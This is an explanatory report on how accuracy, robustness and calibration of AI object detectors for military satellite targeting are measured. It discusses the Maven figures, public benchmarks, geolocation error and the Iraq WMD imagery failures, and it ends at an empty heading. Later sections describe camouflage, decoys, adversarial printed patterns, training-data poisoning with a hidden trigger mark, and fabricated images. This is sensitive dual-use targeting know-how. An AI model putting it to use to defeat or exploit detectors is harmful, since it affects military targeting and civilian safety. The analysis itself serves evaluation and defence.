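Tests of detectors usually report mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it, testers first divide the area shared by the model's box and the labeller's box by the total area the two cover. Many tests require a result of at least 0.5 for the model's box to count as correct. A launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide fills 40 by 10 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. A box of the right size that is three pixels off across the launcher's width scores 280/520, or 0.54, and counts as correct. At four pixels off, it scores 0.43 and counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although an analyst would find the launcher just as easily.

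The testers then rank all detections of a class by confidence score and work down the list, calculating the precision at each correct detection. If an image set contains four launchers and the correct detections rank first, second, fourth and seventh, the precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.57. Their average, 0.83, is the average precision for launchers. A launcher that the model never finds contributes zero. Benchmarks differ in the details of this calculation. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all classes.

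Researchers like mean average precision (mAP) because it compares detectors without requiring a choice of threshold. But an operator works at one threshold and usually cares about only a few classes. A detector that scores 0.90 on each of nine classes of civilian object and 0.30 on launchers has an mAP of 0.84. The measure also depends on the base rate. If testers add a thousand images of empty desert, the false alarms in them lower the score, even though the model is the same.

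### The Maven figures

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for a military system are for Maven. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and that its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are out of date because they describe models that are at least two years old.

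These figures are hard to interpret even as history, because "accuracy" could mean several things. Suppose the test images contained 100 tanks. If 60 percent was recall, Maven found 60 of them and missed 40, perhaps with hardly any false alarms. If it was precision, Maven could have found 95 tanks and added 63 false ones, which would make it very good at pointing another sensor at likely tanks. Or the testers may have given Maven small images that each contained one object, as in MSTAR, and it named 60 in 100 correctly.

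The comparison with people also leaves out how long the analysts had and how well they and the model work together. A model that finds 60 percent of the objects in a few seconds may be more useful in a large search than people who find 84 percent in an hour. If both figures were recall and the misses were independent, combining the model's and the analysts' detections would catch 94 percent of the objects, but it would also include both sets of false alarms.

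NGA has since claimed that its work on Maven improved the models' accuracy "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". NGA names the three tasks separately, which is a step forward, but gives no scores, test set or measure. Without these, an outsider can't tell whether the human analysts worked under realistic conditions or which classes of object the claim holds for, though it may well be true for at least some classes in good images. Air Force Times still gave the 60 percent figure in the present tense after the war with Iran began in 2026, so the old figure still influences the debate.

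### Recent scores on public benchmarks

Public benchmarks, which are shared test sets with fixed scoring rules, can't replace a published test of Maven, but they do show which tasks remain difficult. Abouelhadid, Abuhani and colleagues (2026), in *EO-Jev*, put identical images, questions and answer options to several models that combine vision and language. The first, d3-flash, is a general model without special training on satellite images. EO-Jev is the same model after such training. For each test the researchers also ran the strongest openly available specialist model they could identify. These are some of the results, in percent of correct answers:

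| Task | Test set | d3-flash | Best specialist | EO-Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of scene | AID | 78.1 | 98.5 | 97.8 |
| Naming the type of facility (62 classes) | fMoW | 26.0 | 33.4 | 42.9 |
| Counting objects | DOTA-v2 | 33.8 | 48.3 | 47.7 |
| Counting objects | NWPU VHR-10 | 64.2 | 79.8 | 72.0 |
| Grading damage to buildings | xBD | 41.1 | 48.4 | 65.1 |
| Noticing that an object is absent | VHM | 30.4 | 74.7 | 74.0 |

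Specialist models almost never misidentify the general type of scene in AID, but the best of them gets more than half of the counting questions on DOTA-v2 wrong. At the launcher garrison, a model could therefore correctly report that vehicles are present but be wrong about whether any have left, which is what headquarters asked. Damage grading has improved a good deal, but a score of 65 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing, is a weak basis for deciding whether to strike a building again.

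The VHM questions refer to things that the image doesn't contain, so the correct response is to decline to answer. EO-Jev fails to do so about a quarter of the time. This matters because an officer who asks "What type are the launchers in the yard?" assumes that there are launchers, and the model may answer as if there were. Models can also repeat one answer regardless of the image. When asked which kind of land cover had changed most, d3-flash answered "buildings" to 401 of 468 questions.

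These scores probably overstate the models' accuracy for two reasons. The questions offer a list of answers, which an analyst looking at an unfamiliar site would not have. The test images also often resemble the training images. Extra training raised scores by an average of 23.8 points on datasets that had supplied other images for that training, and by 8.0 points on datasets that had not. Imtiaz, Nasr Azadani and Alamdari (2026), in *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models*, warn that testers who pick their test pixels at random from the same area as the training pixels may overestimate accuracy, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. They also conclude that no single model is the best at every task, so a high rank for mapping crops is little help in choosing a model to find launchers.

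Armed forces can use radar images to search at night and through cloud, but there is less public evidence on how accurately models interpret them than there is for optical images. In *FM4SAR-Bench 1.0*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) rated 116 models relevant to SAR and found that vision-language models built for SAR did not significantly outperform models trained on a mixture of sensors. They attribute this largely to a shortage of public, labelled SAR images. Their comparison supports only cautious conclusions, because it relies on results published by each model's developers instead of one common test. They consider the reliability of SAR vision-language models "insufficiently evaluated" for the tasks that matter most in targeting, such as precise localisation, counting and telling similar targets apart.

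The public test closest to military work is probably RRS-10K, which contains 10,738 optical satellite images of military scenes from 24 countries. Lai, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models on it without extra training and describe the vision-language models' performance as only moderate. General models often confused airports, training grounds and launch sites, which can all have runways, hardstands and long access roads. Many models were also weak at visual grounding, which means marking the part of the image that a phrase refers to. So a model may answer correctly that an image contains a launcher but mark the wrong vehicle.

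### Where the object is

NGA lists positive identification and geolocation as separate goals for its vision models, and they need separate tests. Mean average precision (mAP) relies on the overlap between predicted and labelled boxes within the image, so it can't reveal an error in the geographic coordinates.

The usual measure of horizontal location error is circular error at 90 percent (CE90). Ninety percent of measured points lie within this distance of their true positions. Suppose the east-west and north-south errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. The share of points within a distance r of their true positions is then 1 − exp(−r² / 2σ²). Setting this share to 0.9 gives r = σ × √(2 ln 10), or about 2.15σ. If σ is 5 metres, CE90 is about 10.7 metres.

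Some specifications instead use circular error probable (CEP), the radius that contains half of the points. For the same errors, CEP is 5.9 metres, so a reader who confuses the two measures could think one product is almost twice as precise as an identical one. CE90 describes a whole set of points, usually ones with surveyed positions. One point in ten lies outside the circle, and CE90 doesn't show which points those are or how far off they are.

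The terrain errors described earlier can make the position of one site much less accurate than the rest. If the terrain model puts a hilltop 50 metres too low and the satellite views it from 30 degrees off vertical, a building there appears 50 × tan 30°, or about 29 metres, too far from the satellite. A supplier may truthfully quote a CE90 of 10 metres for images of well-mapped country, but the building's position will still be off by about 29 metres.

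Everything on the hilltop shifts by the same distance in the same direction, so the buildings keep their relative positions and the map looks right. Averaging the coordinates of many objects doesn't reduce the error, because they all share it. A second image taken from the opposite side at the same angle shifts the building 29 metres the other way. The 58-metre gap between the two positions reveals the error and lets software calculate the true height.

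Radar complicates this, because SAR calculates position across the track from an echo's return time. An object that is higher than the terrain model assumes is closer to the satellite, so its echo returns sooner and the software places it too close to the satellite. The displacement is the height error divided by tan 30°, or about 87 metres. If a radar and an optical satellite view the hill from the same side, a shared map could therefore show one parked launcher as two, 116 metres apart. Staff might take the two symbols for two launchers instead of checking the terrain model for a fault.

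Whether 29 metres matters depends on the decision. It makes no difference to a request for another 10-by-10-kilometre image, but if the neighbouring building is 20 metres away, the coordinates may fall on its roof. Even with perfect terrain data, somebody has to choose which point to report. A detector normally gives the centre of its bounding box, which for an L-shaped building can be in the courtyard.

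### What people use it for

Analysts can use satellite images to measure a building, count the vehicles beside it and see when they come and go. The building's function depends on what people do there and why, which analysts can only infer from the traces visible in the images.

How much a trace reveals depends on how often it also appears at places with other functions. Suppose a district has ten walled compounds, one a barracks and nine schools, and that 90 percent of barracks and 60 percent of schools have a large open yard. Seeing a yard multiplies the odds that a compound is the barracks by 90/60, or 1.5, raising them from 1:9 to 1:6, a probability of 14 percent. A sharper image or a better detector would make the analyst surer that she is looking at a yard, but yards would still be just as common at schools. If half of all barracks but only one school in 200 have rows of armoured vehicles,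 seeing those vehicles multiplies the original odds by 100, giving a probability of 92 percent.

Images can be strong evidence of a site's function, and current models extract some of that evidence. EO-Jev scored 42.9 percent on the 62 facility types in fMoW, compared with 1.6 percent for random guessing. But it was still wrong more often than right, even after training on other images from the same collection. A building's function can also change while the building stays the same. According to Air Force Times, the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile struck in February 2026 had once stood inside a military compound's perimeter.

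US intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion shows how a correct identification can lead to a wrong conclusion about purpose. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. The presidential WMD Commission later examined the failure. The Iraq chapter of its report, *Case Study* (2005), traces the judgement mainly to satellite images of distinctive "Samarra-type" tanker trucks at ammunition depots. Iraq had regularly used such trucks to ship chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts identified the trucks and their location correctly, but wrongly inferred that the depots were handling chemical weapons again.

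They then based further conclusions on that one. They took the number of trucks as a sign that chemical weapons had already reached Iraqi forces, and inferred from this that Iraq had restarted production within the past year. After the war, investigators found no such production. NGA re-examined its images of the Al Musayyib barracks, one of the sites thought to show the strongest signs, alongside inspection results and interviews with former commanders there. It concluded that the images showed ordinary maintenance and supply work. The images had not changed, so better resolution or a better truck detector would not have prevented the mistake.

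The analysts needed the equivalent of the schools with yards, an estimate of how often these trucks appeared at depots for other reasons. The Commission says they should have considered possibilities such as water supply and fire suppression. It also objects to "layering", in which analysts build one judgement on another without passing on the uncertainty. The Commission gives no figures for this, but if each of the three inferences had an 80 percent chance of being right, given the one before it, the chance that all three were right would be only 51 percent. A reader who saw only the final judgement couldn't know that it depended entirely on the trucks.

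From March 2002, analysts saw more shipments at suspected Iraqi weapons sites. That same month, the United States had expanded its satellite coverage of Baghdad and suspected weapons sites, and imagery collection against Iraq's weapons programmes more than doubled over 2001 and 2002. Not all of the analysts knew about the change. *Case Study* concludes that the apparent increase in shipments may have been due, at least in part, to the larger number of pictures.

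Suppose a tanker truck is at a depot one day in five. Ten images spread over one year will show it about twice, and fifty images spread over another year will show it about ten times. Counting sightings suggests a fivefold rise, but dividing by the number of images gives 20 percent in both years. Analysts could not make this correction at Al Musayyib, because satellites had not photographed the barracks regularly before March 2002. They had no earlier rate for comparison, so frequent truck visits could have been normal there for years.

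Automated detection makes this error easier to repeat. More satellites produce more detections, and software can plot the increase without anyone having counted the images. NGA intends its ASPEN programme to establish what is normal for an adversary's behaviour, which requires a record of every usable image of a site, including those in which the model found nothing. Dividing detections by the number of images isn't always enough. If staff request more pictures after a tip about unusual activity, satellites take the most pictures when something is already happening, and the rate per image rises too. Images taken on a fixed schedule avoid this bias.

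The Commission faults analysts for treating ambiguous images as evidence that Iraq had resumed producing chemical weapons, despite NGA's own caution that "imagery alone can neither prove nor disprove" a link to chemical weapons. It does not blame them for suspecting, given Iraq's past, that the country still had some chemical weapons capability. The report's *List of Findings and Recommendations* concludes more generally that traditional imagery is of limited use in assessing chemical and biological weapons programmes. Such programmes are especially hard to assess because much of their equipment also has civilian or conventional military uses. A submarine pen is easier to interpret, but much of what detectors find, such as barracks, warehouses, workshops and trucks, is closer to the Iraqi case.

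Analysts can also mistake what an object could do for what its owner wants it for, as happened with Iraq's small drones. Most agencies judged that the drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons. US Air Force intelligence dissented, arguing that any drone could carry such agents but that the small size of these pointed to reconnaissance. Investigators later found that Iraq had developed one of them for reconnaissance and a prototype of another for electronic warfare, although both had the range and payload to deliver a biological agent.

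## Robustness: changed conditions and deliberate deception

An accuracy score describes how a model did on one set of images. Robustness is the accuracy that remains when the images change. Some changes are unintended, such as snow on the launcher garrison, and others are deliberate, such as nets that an opponent hangs over the launchers. Staff can estimate from weather records how often snow will fall, but the opponent chooses where to hang the nets and will prefer the places where they most reduce the detector's accuracy.

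Specialists divide the subject in different ways. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey on recognising targets in radar images, lists new sensors and imaging conditions under generalisation, but natural noise and electronic jamming under robustness. An operator has to know about all of these changes, so a claim that a model is robust should name the change it withstands.

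Testers often report the relative drop in a model's score after conditions change. If recall falls from 90 percent to 60 percent, the relative drop is (90 − 60) / 90, or one third. This measure makes poor models look better than they are, since a detector that finds 10 percent of launchers in both summer and winter has a drop of zero. The score after the change is therefore as important as the drop.

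### How pixels change while the object stays the same

Domain shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Suppose a launcher 3.5 metres tall stands in the same yard all year. When the sun is 60 degrees above the horizon, the launcher's shadow is 2 metres long (3.5 / tan 60°), or 7 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel. On a winter morning with the sun at 20 degrees, the shadow is 9.6 metres long, or 32 pixels, about three times the launcher's width. If all the training images were taken in summer, none of them shows a launcher with a shadow that long.

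Haze reduces contrast. If a launcher reflects 10 percent of the light and the soil around it 30 percent, the soil looks three times as bright. If haze then lets through 80 percent of the reflected light and adds a glow of 10 percent, the sensor records 18 and 34 percent, and the soil looks less than twice as bright.

A satellite image taken at a slant shows the side of a launcher as well as its top. According to the literature review in *Training Domain-invariant Object Detector Faster with Feature Replay and Slow Learner* (2021), most satellite datasets of the time contained only images taken from almost directly overhead, and models trained on them did worse on slanted views. Models can also do worse in a new region because the colours in the images change, even when the satellite is the same.

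A launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 400 pixels at 30 centimetres per pixel, but only 36 at one metre per pixel. *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) explains that this mismatch is common because labellers often need sharp images to see the details, while the images in use may come from satellites with lower resolution.

Software that corrects the images on the ground can also introduce errors. To calculate how much light the ground reflects, it divides the measured brightness by the cosine of the sun's angle from the vertical. If the true angle is 60 degrees and the software uses 61, every pixel comes out about 3 percent too bright. Some satellites also record each colour band at a slightly different moment and angle, so software must then align the bands. If they remain one pixel out of alignment, the red and infrared values for a single point come from two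 neighbouring patches of ground.

### Missing information and unfamiliar images

Accuracy can fall because the changed image contains less information, in which case no detector could do as well as before. It can also fall because the image looks different from the training images, even though the object is still clear enough to recognize. Retraining can fix only the second problem.

*Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) measures the first kind. Satellites that run a detector on board may have to use images without the usual corrections, so the researchers simulated such images from 47 scenes by the satellite company Maxar, containing more than 24,000 labelled ships. They trained three small detectors afresh at each level of image quality and tested each on the type of image it was trained on. Going from 1-metre to 2-metre pixels lowered average precision by between 3.9 and 7.8 points, depending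 on the setting. Moderate blur and noise had little effect, while severe blur combined with severe noise had the most. At 2 metres, the average precision of a detector called YOLOv5s fell from 30 percent at the best combined setting to 17 percent at the worst. The researchers trained each detector only once per setting, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be chance.

Sánchez-de-Miguel, Mercado-Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Atmospheric Turbulence and Pointing Error on Earth Observation*, left the detectors as they were and changed the test images. They trained two ship detectors, YOLOv8 and RetinaNet, using a set of 794 Google Earth images, then simulated the blur and warping that turbulent air causes. Recall, in percent, changed as follows:

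| Simulated turbulence | YOLOv8 | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 77.1 |
| Very weak | 61.2 | 76.8 |
| Weak to moderate | 59.6 | 75.9 |
| Moderate to strong | 38.3 | 68.8 |

A buyer who looked only at the top row would choose YOLOv8. If very weak turbulence were the only disturbance, YOLOv8 would find more ships overall as long as the turbulence affected fewer than about 46 percent of images, and RetinaNet would find more above that level. RetinaNet's scores show that most ships remained detectable in the distorted images, so much of YOLOv8's loss at the weakest turbulence level must come from the detector and not from missing information. Retraining might therefore recover that loss, but Sánchez-de-Miguel and colleagues leave this to future work.

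These percentages may not be reliable forecasts. The study reports recall but not false alarms, so RetinaNet's steady recall may come with false alarms that the table doesn't show. The Google Earth images also contained distortion from the real atmosphere before the simulator added more. The researchers also simulated jitter, small vibrations that shake the camera. Their mildest setting, 5 microradians at an altitude of 617 kilometres, moves the view by about 3 metres, or six pixels. A satellite that shook this much could hardly deliver sharp 50-centimetre images, so the jitter results seem to describe a faulty satellite more than normal operation.

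*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that, for the image classifiers of its time, training methods that helped against artificial distortions gave little or no consistent benefit against real changes in images. A detector retrained on simulated haze therefore still needs to be tested on real hazy images.

Faruk, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *RSPDBench*, separate the two causes more clearly. They tested nine models on degraded images from five datasets, mostly basing the strength of each defect on the published specifications of the Sentinel-2 and Landsat 8 satellites. On one dataset, they then retrained only the small final stage of the models on degraded images. This removed about 75 percent of the losses from noise and from badly matched colour bands. Lower resolution still reduced the original score by about 20 percent, as one would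 expect if the images no longer contained the missing detail.

Their other results make it harder to choose a robust model, because the ranking of models under lower resolution was largely the reverse of their ranking under wrong brightness. When mapping burnt land, lower resolution improved one model while harming others. Several defects together could lower performance by up to 38 points more than the worst of them alone, so adding up the losses from separate tests, or taking the largest, can underestimate the combined loss. Most of these images have pixels of 10 metres or more, far too coarse to show a launcher, and the exact losses would differ for a vehicle detector.

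### New regions and later years

The best-known test across time and place is part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for measuring domain shift. Models had to identify how a building or piece of land was used. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training set held 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the test set held 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. In the worst region, accuracy was 32.3 percent. It rose to 48.6 percent when the training data included images from the test period, so the difficulty of the later images does not fully explain the low accuracy.

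The worst region was generally Africa, which had the second-fewest training images. Oceania had fewer still, so the number of images can't be the whole explanation. The gap between regions appeared only when the year also changed, so testing one change at a time would have missed it. *WILDS* also tried three training methods meant to reduce such losses, but they scored between 30.0 and 31.7 percent, slightly below ordinary training.

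The models in *WILDS* are now old, but newer detectors still lose accuracy when they are used in a new region. *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery* (Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli, 2025) tested six detectors on 16 classes of object, using images with 30-centimetre pixels sorted into tropical, arid and temperate zones. When a detector had training images from only one zone, its mean average precision (mAP) was 7 to 56 percent lower in the other zones than in its own. With training images from more than one zone, the drop was 6 to 47 percent. The arid zone was consistently the easiest for detectors trained elsewhere. An armed force that tests a detector in a desert and then uses it in a temperate country could therefore find it less accurate than the test suggested.

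### Near-perfect radar scores

A radar image changes a great deal with the viewing angle and the ground around the object. Many networks score close to 99 percent on MSTAR, a collection of radar images of military vehicles whose training and test images look very similar. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR and got 99.1 percent. Shaya then blacked out the vehicle in every image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

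The network could do this because the ground around each vehicle type looked alike in the training and test images. With the vehicle visible and the ground blacked out, it scored 98.5 percent. Either the vehicle or the ground is enough for a high score, so we can't tell from the score which one a network uses. Shaya cites earlier work in which removing the ground from the images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 percent, which means the classifier had depended heavily on the ground. Researchers warned about the problem as early as 2004, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark.

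Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle and five kinds of scene. The network trained on vehicles parked on sandstone and bare soil, and then had to recognise the same types in urban, factory and woodland scenes. Guessing would give 2.5 percent. These are the shares of correct answers, in percent:

| What the network received | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
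|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8 | 22.8 |
| Ground only | 75.6 | 6.9 |
| Vehicle only | 94.7 | 30.8 |

The network did better in new scenes without the ground, which had become misleading. But it was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time when given only the vehicle, so removing the background is far from a complete fix. The vehicle's own echoes, its shadow and the ground immediately beside it also differ between scenes.

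Differences in viewing angle caused a similar loss. Average accuracy was 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45 degrees. Shaya kept the total number of training images fixed, so each added angle left fewer images for the others, and spreading the images over more angles brought no gain. Someone with a fixed labelling budget would do better to collect images close to the angles from which the satellites will look.

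Vehicles with no training images at the test angle were harder to recognise when most other vehicles had such images than when none did. At a 45-degree gap, accuracy for these vehicles fell from 22.4 percent to 9.0 percent, because the network assigned them to types it knew from that angle. Armed forces' image libraries are likely to have this imbalance, with many images of their own and older foreign vehicles from every side but few of an opponent's newest launcher. Adding more images of older vehicles could then make the new launcher harder to recognise.

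### Whether foundation models narrow the gap

A foundation model learns from a very large and varied collection of images before engineers adapt it to a particular task. In *EarthShift*, Doerksen and Kerner tested eight such models for satellite data on 11 tasks, which included changes in time, place, scale and sensor. The models did about 20 percent worse after a change, regardless of size or training method. They were about as robust as general image models and models trained from scratch for the task, even though their varied training should leave fewer conditions unfamiliar.

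For radar, Shaya tested SARATR-X, a foundation model trained on about 180,000 SAR images. It relied on the ground more than his ordinary network did, scoring 79.2 percent on MSTAR with the vehicle blacked out, compared with 73.3 percent for the ordinary network. In new scenes it scored only 16.8 percent. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer dataset, is more positive. It finds the foundation model effective compared with other methods, and in its official results SARATR-X scores 19.5 percent, against 16.5 percent for the same type of ordinary network. Which model scores higher evidently depends on the details of training. Scores between 16 and 20 percent are too low for an operator to rely on.

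The results of Al-Emadi and colleagues are more encouraging. Grounding DINO, a detector built on general foundation models, lost 42 percent of its mAP in the tropical zone when its training images came from elsewhere. Yet its score of 7.5 was still slightly above the 7.2 of Faster R-CNN, an older detector trained on local images. Its advantage was larger in the arid zone, but it scored slightly lower than Faster R-CNN in the temperate zone. A model can therefore be the better choice in a new place even if it loses nearly as large a share of its accuracy as other models, because it starts from a higher score.

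Training a model to ignore more kinds of change can also make it miss important ones. Imtiaz and colleagues describe a common method in which a model learns to treat two images of the same place as alike, even if they come from different seasons. If something important happened between the two images, the model may learn to ignore that too. For instance, a model taught to ignore snow might also ignore fresh vehicle tracks in it.

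### Camouflage, decoys and misleading patterns

An opponent can use camouflage to hide real objects, which lowers recall, or decoys to display false ones, which lowers precision. A single accuracy figure may not show which tactic is working.

Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company Aero Center builds semi-autonomous drones, told the news outlet Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged, according to an article on the Air Force Times website. This is a practitioner's estimate from a real war, and he gave no count or test to support it. It also concerns drones, which photograph targets from closer than satellites do and often from the side. Targeting from satellite images, taken from hundreds of kilometres up, may work better or worse, depending on whether the camouflage covers the target from above. Matviyuk thinks autonomous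 targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles move without camouflage. If he is right, the same detector could perform well in the first week of an offensive and badly once the vehicles have dug in.

A decoy has to resemble the real target only in what the sensor records. Suppose an area contains 20 launchers and 60 decoys, and a detector marks 90 percent of the launchers and 70 percent of the decoys as launchers. Only 18 of the 60 objects it marks are real launchers, a precision of 30 percent. The detector may have scored very well at telling launchers from ordinary trucks, but that test would not have revealed this weakness because it included nothing designed to look like a launcher.

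Other patterns mislead the detector more than people. A researcher or an opponent can use a model's own calculations to design a pattern that lowers its score for an object, even if a person would recognise the object at once. In simulation the attacker controls every pixel, but a printed pattern has to work despite sunlight, dirt, haze, the viewing angle and the limits of the camera. Du and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, placed printed patterns on and near real cars and significantly reduced a detector's performance on overhead images. They acknowledge that weather, lighting and distance make such attacks harder against satellites. Their success against a nearby camera shows that such attacks can work outside simulation, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be from orbit. An analyst may also notice an odd pattern on a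 roof, but only if they look at that part of the image.

### Poisoned data and fabricated images

Poisoning means tampering with a model's training data. For example, an attacker might teach a detector to ignore any launcher that carries a certain mark. The detector would still find ordinary launchers, so testing it without the mark would not reveal the tampering. The same weakness arose by accident in MSTAR, where networks learned a false clue that also raised their test scores.

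An opponent can corrupt a model's training and test data without access to anyone's computers. NGA wants to turn analysts' routine observations into training labels, so a decoy that fools an analyst can also mislead the next model and distort its test. Checks on who supplied the labels won't catch the error, because the analyst made it honestly. A later ground photograph or a captured vehicle might reveal the decoy.

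Fabricated images remove the need for a physical decoy. In *Deep Fake Geography?*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to produce false satellite images of Tacoma, Washington, with the landscape features of Seattle or Beijing. They also showed that software could detect such images from traces in their colour and texture. A newer generator may leave different traces, so a detector that works on one generator's images may not work on another's.

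Some invented pixels are not meant to deceive. Imtiaz and colleagues note that generative models can fill gaps left by clouds or sharpen an image beyond its original resolution, and they want tests of whether the results are physically plausible. At the garrison, such a model might fill a cloudy patch with an empty yard, because the yard is usually empty. An analyst who doesn't know about the processing would then think a satellite had captured the yard with no launchers in it.

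### Defences and their limits

Nets that hide a launcher from an optical camera may not hide it from radar, and a painted decoy lacks the radar echo of a metal vehicle. Using several types of sensor therefore helps, but camouflage and decoys call for opposite ways of combining the results. Suppose there are 20 camouflaged launchers and 20 decoys, and each of two sensors marks 60 percent of the launchers and 30 percent of the decoys, with independent errors. If staff accept anything that either sensor marks, they get about 17 launchers and 10 decoys. If they accept only what both mark, they get about 7 launchers and 2 decoys. The first rule suits a request for another satellite pass and the second comes closer to what a strike needs, but no rule both finds the most launchers and accepts the fewest decoys. A decoy that also imitates the radar echo would weaken either rule.

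An out-of-distribution alarm warns that an image looks unlike the training data. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) tested one by training a model on the western half of a European dataset and running it on the eastern half, and also by leaving out one type of land cover at a time. Real changes are not always that distinct, so *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) considers both how well an alarm works and how quickly.

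Detecting changed conditions quickly conflicts with detecting them reliably. Suppose each image gets a score for how unusual it is, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and haze raises the average score by 0.5. An alarm that checks one image at a time and gives false warnings on 5 percent of normal images will detect the haze only 13 percent of the time. If it checks the average of 25 independent images, it will detect the haze 80 percent of the time with the same rate of false warnings. But with one usable image a day, collecting those images takes 25 days. The slower alarm is good for deciding when to retrain a model, but of little use to an officer who must decide within an hour from a single image.

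Deception exposes a more basic weakness in these alarms, which are designed to flag unfamiliar images. Good camouflage makes a launcher look like an ordinary patch of trees, and the training data contain plenty of those, so the alarm is unlikely to go off.

A digital signature protects an image on its way from the sensor to the user. The satellite's computer calculates a short number from the image file and signs that number with a secret key. Changing even one pixel would almost certainly change the number, so a user with the matching public key can check that the image came from that satellite and that nobody has altered it since.

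Correction and tiling change the pixels too, so the original signature no longer matches the image an analyst sees. Each program that processes the image must check the signature on its input, then sign its output and a record of what it did. If one supplier doesn't sign, the user has to trust that step without being able to verify it. An older satellite may have no signing key, in which case its ground station can sign only what it receives. Anyone who steals a key can sign false images. A valid signature confirms where an image came from, but it can't show whether a launcher in the image is real or inflatable.

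### Whether every test score expires

An opponent can make a fixed test score misleading by changing where it keeps its launchers. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of launchers in the open, 50 percent of those under nets and none in sheds. If 80 percent of launchers are in the open, 15 percent under nets and 5 percent in sheds, overall recall is 83.5 percent. The opponent then learns about the detector and moves its launchers, so that 10 percent are in the open, 60 percent under nets and 30 percent in sheds. Overall recall falls to 39.5 percent, although the detector works exactly as well as before in each condition.

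In this example, the average of 83.5 percent is no longer accurate, but the three separate scores still are. When staff learn that launchers have moved under nets, they can recalculate the average only if they have the separate scores. Those scores also become outdated, though more slowly, for instance when the opponent buys a new kind of net. This is one reason to keep testing after deployment.

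Adapting also has drawbacks for the opponent. A launcher in a shed is hard to find, but it usually has to come out to fire. Nets take time to remove, and convincing decoys cost money. The opponent also can't see the detector's output, so it may have to guess which nets work from which launchers survive. The detector loses some of this protection if the opponent obtains the model, or if many countries buy similar detectors from the same few suppliers. The argument is therefore strongest for mobile forces in a long war and much weaker for runways and dams, which are hard to disguise.

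Civilians generally don't arrange their schools and trucks to influence a detector, so the rate at which a model mistakes ordinary trucks for launchers should change only with the season, the region or the trucks themselves. But an opponent can take advantage of this stability by making its launchers look like trucks. If it hides ten launchers among 1,000 real delivery trucks and the images can't distinguish them, each vehicle has about a 1 percent chance of being a launcher. Retraining the detector on the same kind of image cannot raise that figure, and an attacker who treated every apparent delivery truck as a launcher would be wrong about 99 times in 100.

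## Calibrated confidence

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), written at the British defence company QinetiQ, gives the example of a model that scores ten items at 0.7 and gets seven right, which makes it perfectly calibrated on those ten. A detector that scored each of the 1,010 delivery trucks and disguised launchers at 0.01 would also be calibrated, because about 1 percent of the vehicles are launchers, but it could not tell the launchers from the trucks.

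Calibration is separate from accuracy. A detector that marks 100 objects with 0.3 confidence and is correct on 30 of them is well calibrated, even though most of its marks are wrong. A detector that marks 100 objects with 0.99 confidence and is correct on 90 is more accurate but overconfident, since its scores imply one error and it makes ten. An operator can allow for the first detector's errors by sending a drone to check each mark. The second detector is more dangerous because a score of 0.99 makes that check seem unnecessary.

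### Measuring the gap

To draw a reliability diagram, testers sort labelled detections into bins by score and plot the share of correct detections in each bin against the bin's average score. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and overconfidence puts points below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, N the total number, acc_b the share correct in the bin and conf_b its average score. An invented test of 500 detections might give this:

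| Average score | Detections | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 200 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is (100 × 0.05 + 200 × 0.10 + 200 × 0.15) / 500, or 0.11.

A low ECE can hide the errors that matter to a commander. Suppose a detector produces 10,000 detections, 9,800 of them with low, perfectly calibrated scores. The other 200 score 0.9, but only 70 percent of them are correct. The ECE is then 0.004, which looks excellent. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin holds 200 detections that score 0.9, half from desert and half from towns. If all 100 desert detections are correct but only 80 of the town detections are, the bin is 90 percent correct and appears perfectly calibrated. Yet detections in towns are wrong twice as often as their score implies.

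ECE usually covers only the model's top answer. If a model rates a building "barracks" at 0.8 and "school" at 0.2, the 0.2 may matter more, but a low ECE is not evidence that the 0.2 is accurate. Lane makes the same point about safety-critical uses, where an unlikely outcome can have the worst consequences.

Detectors also give scores only for the objects they mark. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that they give no probability that an area is empty. A report of "no launchers in the yard" therefore normally reaches headquarters without a probability. When the paper tested estimates of this probability based on detection scores, a correction fitted to areas of one size cut the ECE from 0.99 to 0.002 but failed on areas of other sizes.

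### The same score in a new region

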